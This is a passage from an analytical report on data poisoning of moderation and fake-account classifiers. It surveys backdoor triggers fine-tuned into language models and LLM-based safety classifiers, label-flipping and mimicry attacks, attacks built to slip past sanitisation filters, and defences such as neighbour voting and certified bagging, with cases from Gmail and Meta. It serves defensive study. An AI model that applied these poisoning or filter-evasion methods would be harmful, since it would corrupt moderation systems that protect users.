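Fine-tuning is closer to what a platform does when it builds a moderation classifier. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. When they varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They found the same result with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo.

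The counting argument used earlier for accounts offers an explanation. Clean data rarely contain an invented trigger, so adding clean examples does little to counter the link between trigger and label that a classifier learns from the poison. Without a trigger, the poison has to outweigh correctly labelled examples that resemble the target. Suppose one comment in every thousand is of the target's type and moderators have labelled all of these abusive. A training set of 10,000 comments contains 10 of them, and a set of 100,000 contains 100. If the classifier followed the majority label among similar comments, an attacker would need 11 false examples in the smaller set and 101 in the larger, or about 0.1% of each. On this reasoning, the success of a trigger attack depends on the number of poisoned examples, while the success of an attack like the one on misogyny moderation depends on something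 closer to their share of the training set.

Souly and colleagues did not test attacks without triggers. In their fine-tuning experiments, they also kept the number of clean refusals equal to the number of poisoned examples, so nearly all the extra clean data was harmless instructions. A moderation dataset that grew tenfold would normally also contain about ten times as many correctly labelled examples of abuse. The AI company Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the result to simple triggers and low-stakes behaviour.

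The effect may also fade. When Souly and colleagues continued training a poisoned model on clean text, a trigger that switched its answers from English to German slowly weakened, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poison. A platform might get some of this benefit by updating an existing classifier on clean posts, but retraining on its whole collection would reintroduce the old poison each time.

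### Moderation models built from language models

Platforms have good reason to fine-tune language models on their own posts. *Sensitive Content Classification in Social Media* (2025) assembled a dataset covering six kinds of content, including self-harm, drugs and spam. Models fine-tuned on it clearly outperformed unmodified ones, and OpenAI's models trailed the fine-tuned models by 10–15% overall. But fine-tuning also lets attackers corrupt a model by poisoning its training data.

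Some moderation models need retraining less often. Kath and colleagues explain that Llama Guard, a family of models that Meta fine-tuned for moderation, accepts a written policy along with the text it judges. An administrator can therefore ban a new topic without collecting examples of it, which gives an attacker no new training data to corrupt. Any poison in the original fine-tuning data would remain.

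*ToxScreen* (2026) shows that researchers can plant triggers in such classifiers, and that the triggers are hard to find again when the classifier is fragile. The researchers fine-tuned triggers into six language models, with safety classification among the tasks, and then searched for pieces of text that changed a model's answer. On a classifier built from Qwen3-4B, 97% of randomly chosen candidates changed the label, so the planted trigger did not stand out. On a classifier built from OLMo-3-7B, 22 other candidates ranked above the planted trigger. If the unpoisoned versions are equally fragile, an attacker could get a post through by adding almost any of these candidates, without poisoning the data. A defender can still detect the fragility, which *ToxScreen* treats as a warning sign.

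None of these experiments varies the amount of clean data for a moderation classifier while keeping the number of poisoned posts fixed. Researchers could fine-tune the same model separately on 10,000 and 100,000 labelled posts, add the same 100 poisoned posts each time, and repeat this with and without a trigger. The larger set should contain proportionally more abuse of the targeted type. If the attack without a trigger weakened as the dataset grew, platforms could protect likely targets by collecting more correctly labelled examples of the abuse those targets receive. If it did not, a larger dataset would protect them no better against ordinary-looking poisoned comments than against triggers.

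## Filters that look for poisoned records

A defender can search the training set for false records and remove or relabel them before retraining, instead of diluting them with more clean data. Most filters assume either that false records have unusual features or that their labels disagree with those of similar records. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) points out that common filters rely on the first assumption, that poison lies far from the clean data. Mimicry defeats such filters because the attacker chooses feature values typical of real users.

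### Distance from the average account

Price tested a filter based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a record lies from the average of the data. It takes into account how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. With one feature, it is the number of standard deviations from the mean. With two features that lie *z*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub> standard deviations from their means and have a correlation of *ρ*, the distance *D* is given by:

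*D*² = (*z*<sub>1</sub>² − 2*ρz*<sub>1</sub>*z*<sub>2</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>²)/(1 − *ρ*²)

Suppose posts written and likes given have a correlation of 0.8. An account two standard deviations above average on both has a distance of 2.1. An account equally high on posts but average on likes has a distance of 3.3, because people who post that much usually give more likes than average.

For each type of bot, Price used the two most important features to calculate each record's distance and removed the most distant 20% of records. This should do little against copies with reversed labels, because a copy has the same features as its original and the filter removes both or neither. Price copied accounts at random, so false labels should be about as common among the remaining records as before. With 20 false copies per 100 accounts, the filter would discard a fifth of the data and leave the poisoning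 rate near 16.7%. Price gives the measured results only in charts, but still considered false labels the attacker's best option after testing the filter.

Relabelling a real account does not make it an outlier, because label flipping adds nothing strange-looking to the data, as *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) notes. A filter could instead measure each record's distance from the average of its labelled class. This might catch a crude spambot labelled genuine, but it would miss a bot whose feature values are typical of genuine accounts.

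The filter worked much better against the bots with added likes, partly because the number of likes was one of the two features it measured. It removed most of the damage to the linear spambot model, whose accuracy appeared to rise above its level before the attack. The filter may have improved the model by removing extreme counts, which can distort a linear model even without an attack. If Price also took the test records from the filtered data, the test became easier too.

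*Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018) proposed using trusted records to decide what counts as unusual. As Price describes it, the defender checks a small set of records, trains an outlier detector on each class, and removes new records that score above a threshold. With 20% poison in a collection of spam emails, the filter brought the error rate from 19.5% back to its clean level of 11.2%. The method fails if the trusted set is poisoned. It also gives only limited protection against relabelling, according to Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*.

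### Votes among similar records

Paudice and colleagues looked for records whose labels differ from those of similar records. Their method, label sanitisation, finds the records most similar to each training record. If a large enough share of these neighbours have the same label, the method gives the record that label.

The researchers tested the filter on three datasets, using a linear classifier trained on only 100 records. They used a separate set of 100 trusted records to choose the number of neighbours. When an attacker reversed the 20 labels chosen to do the most harm, the error rate rose to between 2.8 and 6 times its clean level. The filter brought it back close to normal on all three datasets. Without an attack, the filter made the classifier slightly worse, probably because it changed some correct labels.

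Kantartopoulos and colleagues used a similar rule on their Twitter data. They compared each record with five neighbours and suspected its label if more than 60% of them (at least four) had the opposite label.

Suppose an attacker relabels 7% of a large group of similar fake accounts as genuine, choosing them at random. Assume that each neighbour has a 7% chance of a false label, independently of the others. The filter catches a relabelled account if at least four of its five neighbours still have the true label. The chance of this is:

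0.93⁵ + 5 × 0.07 × 0.93⁴ = 0.696 + 0.262 = 0.958

The filter therefore catches about 96% of the false labels. It wrongly suspects only about one in 9,000 of the correct ones.

If 60% of the labels in the group are false, the same calculation gives:

0.4⁵ + 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴ = 0.010 + 0.077 = 0.087

Now the filter catches only about 9% of the false labels and wrongly suspects 34% of the correct ones. Relabelling every suspected account would raise the share of false labels from 60% to about 68%. If the group made up 1% of the training data, falsifying 0.6% of all labels would be enough for the attack.

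The independence assumption holds for random relabelling but not for an attack on a whole cluster. In the 2020 data, a tweet's nearest neighbours were probably other tweets by the same account, and random relabelling would leave most of them with correct labels. An attacker who relabelled all of an account's tweets would give the tweet and those neighbours the same false label.

The calculation also assumes that a record is not counted among its own five neighbours, but the published algorithm does not specify this. If the record were counted, the filter would catch a false label only when the other four neighbours all disagreed with it, which would happen for 75% of false labels in the first case and 3% in the second.

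### The repairs of 2020

Kantartopoulos and colleagues reported large improvements after using the filter. In the table, the results for 12 periods are averages.

| Attack | Clean accuracy | After attack | After repair | Records poisoned | Records relabelled in repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling, whole dataset | 81% | 48% | 81% | 7% | 10% |
| Insertion, whole dataset | 81% | 38% | 88% | 5% | 10% |
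| Relabelling, 12 periods | 83% | 44% | 71% | 5% | 8.9% |
| Insertion, 12 periods | 83% | 67% | 77% | 10% | 16% |

The repairs changed more labels than the attacks had falsified. In six of the 12 relabelling periods, the attacker altered 1% of the records and the repair altered 8% or 10%, so at least seven of every eight records the repair changed were ones the attacker had not touched. The published filter only counts suspected records, and the paper does not explain how records were then chosen for relabelling.

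The paper says that the repair changed some labels from legitimate to fake. This may explain how accuracy rose from 81% before the attack to 88% after the repair. Suppose 81 of every 100 original records were fake. The attacker adds five records labelled legitimate, and the repair changes about 10 of the 105 labels from legitimate to fake. A program that called everything fake would then agree with about 87% of the labels. If the test data contained repaired labels, the reported 88% may not be a real improvement. The same calculation gives 84% for the relabelling attack, compared with a reported 81%.

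The repair also lowered accuracy in four of the 12 insertion periods, although the paper counts only periods 2, 5 and 9 as failures.

| Period | Clean accuracy | After insertion | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 63% | 44% |
| 4 | 98% | 87% | 82% |
| 5 | 37% | 83% | 31% |
| 9 | 98% | 47% | 30% |

In period 5, the repair may only have reversed the attack, since it brought accuracy back near that period's unusually low clean level. The repair failed in the other three results. In the relabelling test, it never lowered accuracy, but it left period 7 at 36% and raised period 9 only from 51% to 52%. These results give little reason to expect the filter to work reliably on a live network.

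### The label as another feature

*Curie* (Laishram and Phoha, 2016) proposes another way to find labels that do not fit. Its filter clusters records by their features alone. It then adds the label, multiplied by a weight *ω*, as another coordinate and removes records that are unusually far from the others in their cluster.

Suppose all the records in a large cluster should have the same label, but a share *p* have the opposite one. The label then adds about *ω*²(1 − *p*) to a false record's average squared distance and *ω*²*p* to a correct record's. With 5% false labels, these amounts are 0.95*ω*² and 0.05*ω*², so the false records stand out. With 60%, they are 0.4*ω*² and 0.6*ω*², so the correct records look more suspicious. Like neighbour voting, Curie needs most of the labels in each group to be right.

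Laishram and Phoha tested the Curie filter on 2,500 images of the digits 0 and 1. Adding 125 poisoned records reduced a support vector machine's accuracy from 99.2% to 85.1%, and Curie restored it to 99.0%. They warned that an attacker might design records that passed the filter and still corrupted the classifier, but they knew of no such attack.

### Attackers who know the filter

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* developed attacks of this kind two years later but did not test them on Curie. Its five filters included one based on distance from the class average and one based on distance from the nearest neighbours. Despite the filters, adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24%, while the older attacks in the study failed.

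The new attacks placed false records close together, so that each had near neighbours and passed a filter that removes isolated points. They also kept records within the distance from the class average that the filter allowed. A set of accounts created by one program could form such a cluster. The attackers knew the filters, the clean training data and the test data, which makes this a worst case. The researchers note that a human expert might still recognise some of the records as strange.

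*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) tested filters against an attack that reversed 3% of the labels on 50,000 images. The false labels taught a classifier to mistake trucks for deer, or dogs for cats, whenever an image contained a faint pattern. The table compares two of the filters. SPECTRE, an established filter, examines the internal values of a classifier trained on the poisoned data. The other filter compares each image with the average of every class.

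| Attack | Filter | Images removed | Accuracy after retraining | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks as deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Trucks as deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Trucks as deer | Class averages | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dogs as cats | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dogs as cats | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dogs as cats | Class averages | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

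The class-average filter measured similarity with a public image model that had been trained without the labels. This choice mattered more than the formula for scoring records. For dogs and cats, a neighbour check had an AUC of 0.967 with this model, but only 0.546, close to chance, with the internal values of the poisoned classifier. Training on the false labels had made the classifier's internal values for the mislabelled images more like those of their false class. A filter for accounts can avoid this problem by comparing follower counts and other recorded features instead of the internal values of a trained graph neural network. However, the owner of a fake account can also change many of its features, whereas the image attack changed only labels.

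Dey and Islam also found that better detection scores did not always produce safer classifiers. On images of dogs and cats, a method called Confident Learning had a slightly higher AUC than the class-average filter (0.959 against 0.951). But when both methods removed the same number of images, the attack succeeded 67.3% of the time after Confident Learning and 25.7% after the class-average filter. A defender should therefore retrain the classifier on the filtered data and measure the remaining damage.

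The ranking changed again when the attacker knew the filter and chose labels that would look ordinary to it. On dogs and cats, the class-average filter caught only 1.4% of the false labels, while a neighbour vote caught 58.5%. Under the same limit on how suspicious the labels could look, the attacker could place only five false labels against the neighbour vote, compared with 579 against the class-average filter.

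Having to avoid a filter also weakened the attack. In the tests against informed attackers, the success rate was 14% to 24% with filtering and only four or five percentage points higher without it. A filter can therefore help even when it catches few false labels, because it limits what the attacker can do. Dey and Islam's attacker could choose which labels to change but did not redesign the whole attack around the filter, so a more capable attacker might do better.

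They suggest estimating the danger in advance by counting how many records would pass the filter if someone reversed their labels. No truck relabelled as a deer would pass, but 265 dogs relabelled as cats would. The equivalent on a social network is the number of fake accounts whose nearest neighbours are mostly genuine, and mimicry increases that number.

### Limiting the effect of each record

A defender can also limit the influence of false records without removing them. One method is bagging, which trains many classifiers on random samples of the training set and combines their predictions by vote. In *Bagging classifiers for fighting poisoning attacks in adversarial classification tasks*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2011) treated poisoned records as a kind of outlier and found bagging promising for spam filtering and web intrusion detection.

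Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved a guarantee that works even when the false records look normal. If the samples are small, most contain no poison. Suppose the leading label receives a share *p*<sub>1</sub> of the votes and the runner-up *p*<sub>2</sub>. With samples of *k* records from a set of *n*, changing any *r* records cannot reverse the decision as long as:

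1 − (1 − *r*/*n*)<sup>*k*</sup> < (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)/2

The left side is the chance that a sample contains at least one changed record. In the worst case, each such sample moves one vote from the leader to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two votes.

For example, suppose each classifier is trained on a sample of 100 from 50,000 accounts, and 90% of the classifiers label an account fake. That decision will stay the same even if 254 records, about 0.5% of the data, are changed. In the earlier retraining example, where 200 false records entered a set of 50,000 in each round, the attacker would pass this limit in the second round. Samples of 1,000 would give each classifier more to learn from but reduce the limit to 25. On handwritten digits, Jia and colleagues guaranteed correct answers for 91.1% of test images even with 100 poisoned training records.

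Another method divides the training set into separate parts and trains one classifier on each, so a false label can affect only one vote. If 1,000 classifiers vote 700 to 300, 199 false labels cannot reverse the result. The 21 voting forests tested by Anisetti and colleagues could be guaranteed to withstand at most ten false labels, yet they lost little accuracy when a quarter of the labels, chosen at random, were wrong. The guaranteed number is much smaller because it covers the worst possible choice of labels.

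These calculations assume that one false label is enough to reverse a classifier's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many false labels each classifier could withstand. On a set of 50,000 photographs, a single undivided model still had some guaranteed correct answers after 1,000 label changes, or 2% of the data, whereas the earlier method had none beyond 500. The new guarantee covers relabelling but not inserted records, and it is exact only for idealised, infinitely wide neural networks. The settings that make it practical to calculate may reduce accuracy on clean data.

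Other researchers are extending these guarantees. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, calculated how many decisions the same poison could change at once. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) adapts the method of dividing data into parts so that it works on graphs. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) covers attacks that change a small number of records by any amount, and *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) certifies ordinary training without dividing the data. Under all of these guarantees, a guaranteed decision can still be wrong if the classifier would have made the same mistake after training on clean data.

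### Unusual but genuine users

Filters can harm genuine users who resemble fakes. Suppose that each neighbour in the earlier group of 80 fake and 20 genuine accounts has an 80% chance of being fake. A genuine account then has a 74% chance that at least four of its five neighbours are fake. Relabelling every suspected account would wrongly mark about 15 of the 20 genuine accounts as fake, even without an attack. The share labelled fake would rise from 80% to 94%. A platform that suspended accounts with a score above 90% would suspend these users too.

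Paudice and colleagues expected such mistakes to affect both classes about equally. But in this group, the filter would change the label of fewer than one of the 80 fakes.

Distance filters remove unusual users from the training data. Price's rule would discard about 1,200 of the 6,135 accounts in the spambot task even if none were poisoned, leaving the classifier with fewer examples of people with extreme counts. A small trusted set may leave out the same people. If a type of user makes up one in every 1,000 genuine accounts, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of including none of them. Reviewers can reduce this risk by adding rare types of user to the set.

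A platform can also have people check suspected records instead of deleting or relabelling them automatically. To catch 90% of the false labels in Dey and Islam's experiment, the class-average filter had to flag 1,419 truck and deer images, 95% of which had false labels. For dogs and cats, it had to flag 3,432 images, only 39% of which had false labels. People can easily tell a dog from a cat, but suspected accounts would be harder to check, since Cresci and colleagues' paid workers mistook most social bots for real people.

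## What is known from live services

In the attacks described so far, researchers altered the data themselves. The clearest first-hand account of attempted attacks on a live service concerns email. Social networks have described people filing false complaints in bulk, but none appears to have published a case in which such complaints changed a retrained classifier.

### Spam marked "not spam" in Gmail

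Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Google recorded at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

This is an attempt at relabelling, but it takes much less access than in the Twitter experiments, since Gmail gives every user a button to relabel messages. Bursztein does not say how many false reports the spammers sent, whether Google trained any version of the filter on them, or how much more spam got through. The account is good evidence that attackers try to poison a live filter, but it doesn't show that they succeeded. Gmail also combined several classifiers with a system that tracked senders' reputations, so misleading one classifier might not have changed what reached people's inboxes.

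Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples each user can contribute. Suppose a million honest users report one email each and 10,000 spammer accounts report 100 each, so that half of the reports are false. With a limit of five reports per user, the spammers' share falls to 4.8%, and they would need 200,000 accounts to get back to half.

Some operators can create that many accounts. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes more than 575,000 mostly dormant Facebook accounts, created predominantly in Pakistan. Meta thinks their creators were storing them so that they would look old and legitimate when used for scams. Meta found the accounts partly because a program had combined Hindi names in ways a native speaker would be very unlikely to choose. Nothing suggests that anyone meant to use these accounts for poisoning, but a per-user limit protects the training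 data only if the platform also controls account creation.

Bursztein also recommends comparing each new classifier with the old one and testing it on a trusted set before it goes live. Either check could reveal a large shift even if nobody had noticed the false reports.

### False complaints about real users

Bursztein also counts the abuse of feedback against legitimate users and content as poisoning. He cites a 2017 case in which users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its ranking in app stores. This report uses the term more narrowly, so the ratings would count as poisoning only if someone later trained a classifier on them. The same applies to a false complaint that gets an account removed immediately.

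Meta has removed several networks for filing false complaints. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) described one in Vietnam that reported activists and other critics of the government for invented violations. Its members mostly used real and duplicate accounts, and sent hundreds or sometimes thousands of complaints against their targets. JURIST's *Meta announces removal of three state-linked fake account networks* (2023) described a network in Bolivia, linked to the government and the ruling party, that combined fake accounts with mass reporting of opposition figures. Both networks were trying to get people or their posts removed from Facebook. Neither report mentions training labels, retraining or any measured damage to a classifier.

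The number of mass-reporting networks is also unclear. Meta's *Security* page gives a total of more than 200 networks since 2017, but this combines mass reporting with influence operations, espionage and coordinated harassment. The August 2026 report covers five kinds of threat, none of which is mass reporting.

False complaints could have reached Facebook's training data, because user reports supplied some of the "abusive" labels in the first stage of its 2021 system. But mass reporting is an inefficient way to poison a classifier that learns from one label per account, because a thousand complaints about one activist would produce at most one false label. According to Xu and colleagues, the first stage used about 32 million "abusive" labels, so false labels on 100 activists would have made up only 0.0003% of them. Those labels could still matter if the data contained few other accounts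 like the activists'. The second stage relied mainly on reviewers who labelled randomly chosen accounts, so complaints would not have affected which accounts they reviewed.

A lack of complaints can also mislead a platform. In 2026 Meta removed more than 500,000 accounts and Pages that used AI-generated religious, political and celebrity posts to find victims for gift-card fraud. People often took the posts for ordinary junk, and for that reason many may never have reported them. If a platform treated unreported accounts as genuine when it retrained its classifier, such a network would add false labels to the training data even if its operators didn't intend to.

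### What platforms disclose about labels and retraining

The 2021 paper by Xu and colleagues is still the most detailed public description of how a large platform trains such a classifier. Some of its "abusive" labels could come from earlier versions of Facebook's general abuse detectors, so one model's mistakes could pass to the next. Xu and colleagues report that Facebook retrained the system regularly, but they don't say how often. They acknowledge that an adversary might be able to manipulate the results by causing enough human reviewers to make mistakes. The team was experimenting with using fewer examples from each large cluster of similar accounts, so that a single attack would have less influence.

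Facebook was well placed to detect general damage because reviewers labelled 20,000 randomly chosen users every day. Over one month, they found that an average of 3.8% were abusive. The standard error of one day's sample is about 0.14 percentage points, so a rise to 4.3% would probably have been visible within days. The classifier's precision also stayed at or above 97%. A large, successful poisoning attack during that month is therefore unlikely, unless it also fooled the reviewers.

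The daily sample would have been little use against a small attack. If poisoning had protected 1,000 of two billion accounts, one of them would have appeared in the sample about once every 100 days.

Later disclosures contain much less detail. In a December threat report, Meta (2025) says the same system is still central to its detection of fake accounts. It says the system analyses the behaviour of individual accounts as well as their connections, whereas the 2021 version deliberately excluded features of the account itself. Either the newer description is imprecise or Meta has changed the design, in which case the published details about labels may also be out of date.

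Meta discusses data poisoning in its threat reports as a danger to generative AI. Several research organisations suspect that Portal Kombat, a Russia-linked network of news sites, publishes articles partly to influence the text that AI models train on. Meta says it keeps such sites out of its training data, which protects a chatbot's sources but does not protect the labels used to train an account classifier.

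Published error rates cannot reveal poisoning either. In March 2026 Meta reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content on Facebook and Instagram. Its false positives had briefly more than doubled in late 2025, which Meta attributed to a bug. A poisoned classifier could have caused the same rise, and only Meta had the records needed to identify the cause. Meta also said in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that it would publish such figures twice a year instead of every quarter.

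EU law requires platforms to let users appeal against moderation decisions. The European Commission says users have appealed against 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures, and that the platforms reversed 30% of them. This is not the error rate for all decisions, since people are more likely to appeal when they think a decision is wrong. But about 50 million decisions would have been doubtful training labels if the platforms had stored them without the later correction. The figure does not separate honest mistakes from the results of manipulation.

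The EU also requires transparency reports, but these focus on enforcement. Snap's *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026) comes with separate data files on notices, appeals, automated tools and staff. None of the file names refers to training labels.

### Public datasets as substitutes

Researchers who cannot see a platform's labels have to use public datasets, which were labelled in very different ways. Price, among others, used one such dataset, Cresci-2017. The table shows how its main groups were labelled, the average date their members joined Twitter, and how many accounts Twitter had suspended by the time Cresci and colleagues checked.

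| Group | Basis for the label | Average year of creation | Suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine users | Answered a question from the researchers | 2011 | 0.1% |
| Social bots, political | Researchers compared suspected accounts | 2012 | 4.6% |
| Social bots, phone app | Researchers compared suspected accounts | 2014 | 3.8% |
| Social bots, Amazon products | Researchers compared suspected accounts | 2011 | 0.0% |
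| Spambots from an earlier study | Posted known malicious links | 2009 | 8.6% |
| Spambots, scam links | Repeatedly sent people scam links | 2014 | 99.0% |
| Fake followers | Bought from online shops | 2012 | 73.5% |

Twitter had suspended only 180 of the 4,918 social bots. A platform that took its "genuine" examples from accounts it had never penalised could therefore have included almost any of the other bots. This is some of the best evidence from a live network that false labels can build up without an attack, but it does not show that Twitter trained on such labels.

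Cresci and colleagues called the genuine users in this dataset a random sample, but Hays and colleagues found that they had all tweeted the word "earthquake". They came from an earlier project on natural disasters. Hays and colleagues also found at least two yes-or-no questions that each separate people from bots in the dataset with 98% accuracy. One of the two works only because of how the researchers collected the accounts.

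A dataset in which a single trait identifies most bots can make relabelling look harder than it would be on a real platform. If 98 of every 100 accounts with the trait are bots, an attacker has to relabel 49 of those bots as genuine to reverse the majority. In a group of 60 bots and 40 people, which is closer to the difficult cases a platform faces, relabelling 11 is enough. The same dataset can make mimicry look easier than it would be on a real platform, because a bot has to change only one trait to pass, rather than the many that another detector might rely on.

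Other datasets have similar problems. In one, accounts were labelled as spambots if they had posted links from public blacklists, and others found in the same search were labelled as genuine. A spammer whose links were not yet on a list would count as a real user. Human labellers tend to suspect accounts whose opinions they disagree with, so their mistakes may fall mostly on certain groups. When Hays and colleagues compared bots of the same type, they could tell which dataset a bot came from with simple rules. A loss of accuracy measured on one dataset may therefore not apply to another, let alone to a live network.

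In a later reply, Cresci and colleagues call part of this criticism unfair. They argue that a simple rule fitted to one dataset should do well on it, and that this does not make more general detectors useless. They also object that Hays and colleagues tested only detectors trained on labelled accounts, not those that look for coordinated groups. These are reasonable defences of the detectors, but a poisoning experiment also depends on the quality of the dataset, and the two sides largely agree about that. Cresci and colleagues accept that the method can expose biases in datasets, warn that the accounts in them are usually a few years older than the publication, and say that many new detectors still train partly on obsolete data.

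They recommend several independent annotators, published labelling rules and a score for how automated an account is instead of a yes-or-no label. These measures would make honest mistakes easier to find but would not give researchers the labels that platforms use. The Russian tweets used in 2020, which included no known genuine users, are an even poorer substitute for those labels.

### Less access for researchers

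Newer public data would help, but it has become harder to collect. Twitter ended free research access to its data in 2023. Meta had used its CrowdTangle tool to share data on about 100 removed influence networks with selected researchers, and in 2021 Gleicher announced plans to include more. Meta closed CrowdTangle in 2024. In Europe, an investigation into TikTok's data access for researchers was still open in December 2025, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*.

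Restricted access also makes old datasets less useful. Some contain only the ID numbers of accounts, so each new team has to download the profiles and posts again. Hays and colleagues left out two such datasets because too much time had passed. Without affordable access, researchers cannot check whether an account labelled genuine years ago later turned out to be fake. They are also more likely to reuse the few complete collections.

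To detect poisoning on a platform, researchers would need not only posts and profiles but also a record of who or what supplied each label, when it changed and which version of the classifier used it. A platform could measure the effect of poisoning itself without releasing any of this. It could train a copy of its classifier on real data with a known number of false labels, test the copy on accounts that reviewers had checked, and publish how much performance fell. The copy would never be used to make decisions about real users. In 2021, Facebook already had most of what this experiment requires, including the daily sample of reviewed accounts.

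### Rare attacks or hidden ones

One explanation for the lack of known cases is that evasion is easier. Someone who changes an account soon learns whether it survives, and Facebook had seen attackers adapt to new detectors within hours. Someone who poisons the training data has to wait until the classifier is retrained, on a date kept secret, and may never find out whether the poisoning worked. If it does work, competitors with similar accounts benefit too. Bursztein describes a large underground trade in tools and accounts for getting past existing defences, which suggests that attackers expect evasion to bring the best return on their money.

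This argument has limits, as shown by Gmail, where submitting a label took only a click and spammers repeatedly tried poisoning. Poisoning takes much more effort at a service that picks accounts at random and has its own staff label them. It is therefore probably more common against filters that learn directly from user feedback than against classifiers like Facebook's.

Attacks may also happen without the public hearing of them. Outsiders know about the Gmail attempts only because a Google employee described them. Platforms have a legitimate reason for secrecy, since attackers could learn from a detailed description which reports count and how quickly they take effect. Bursztein himself advises companies to reveal as little as possible to anyone testing their defences. Platforms may also miss small attacks, particularly if their reviewers mistake the attackers' accounts for real users.

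A platform would find it hard to miss a large attack that made a classifier much worse, and users would probably notice some of the results, even if they could not identify the cause. The lack of any known case on a social network is therefore modest evidence that such attacks are rare or usually fail. It is hardly any evidence about attacks meant to protect a few hundred accounts, because those would probably not show up in the published error rates or in a daily sample of 20,000 users.
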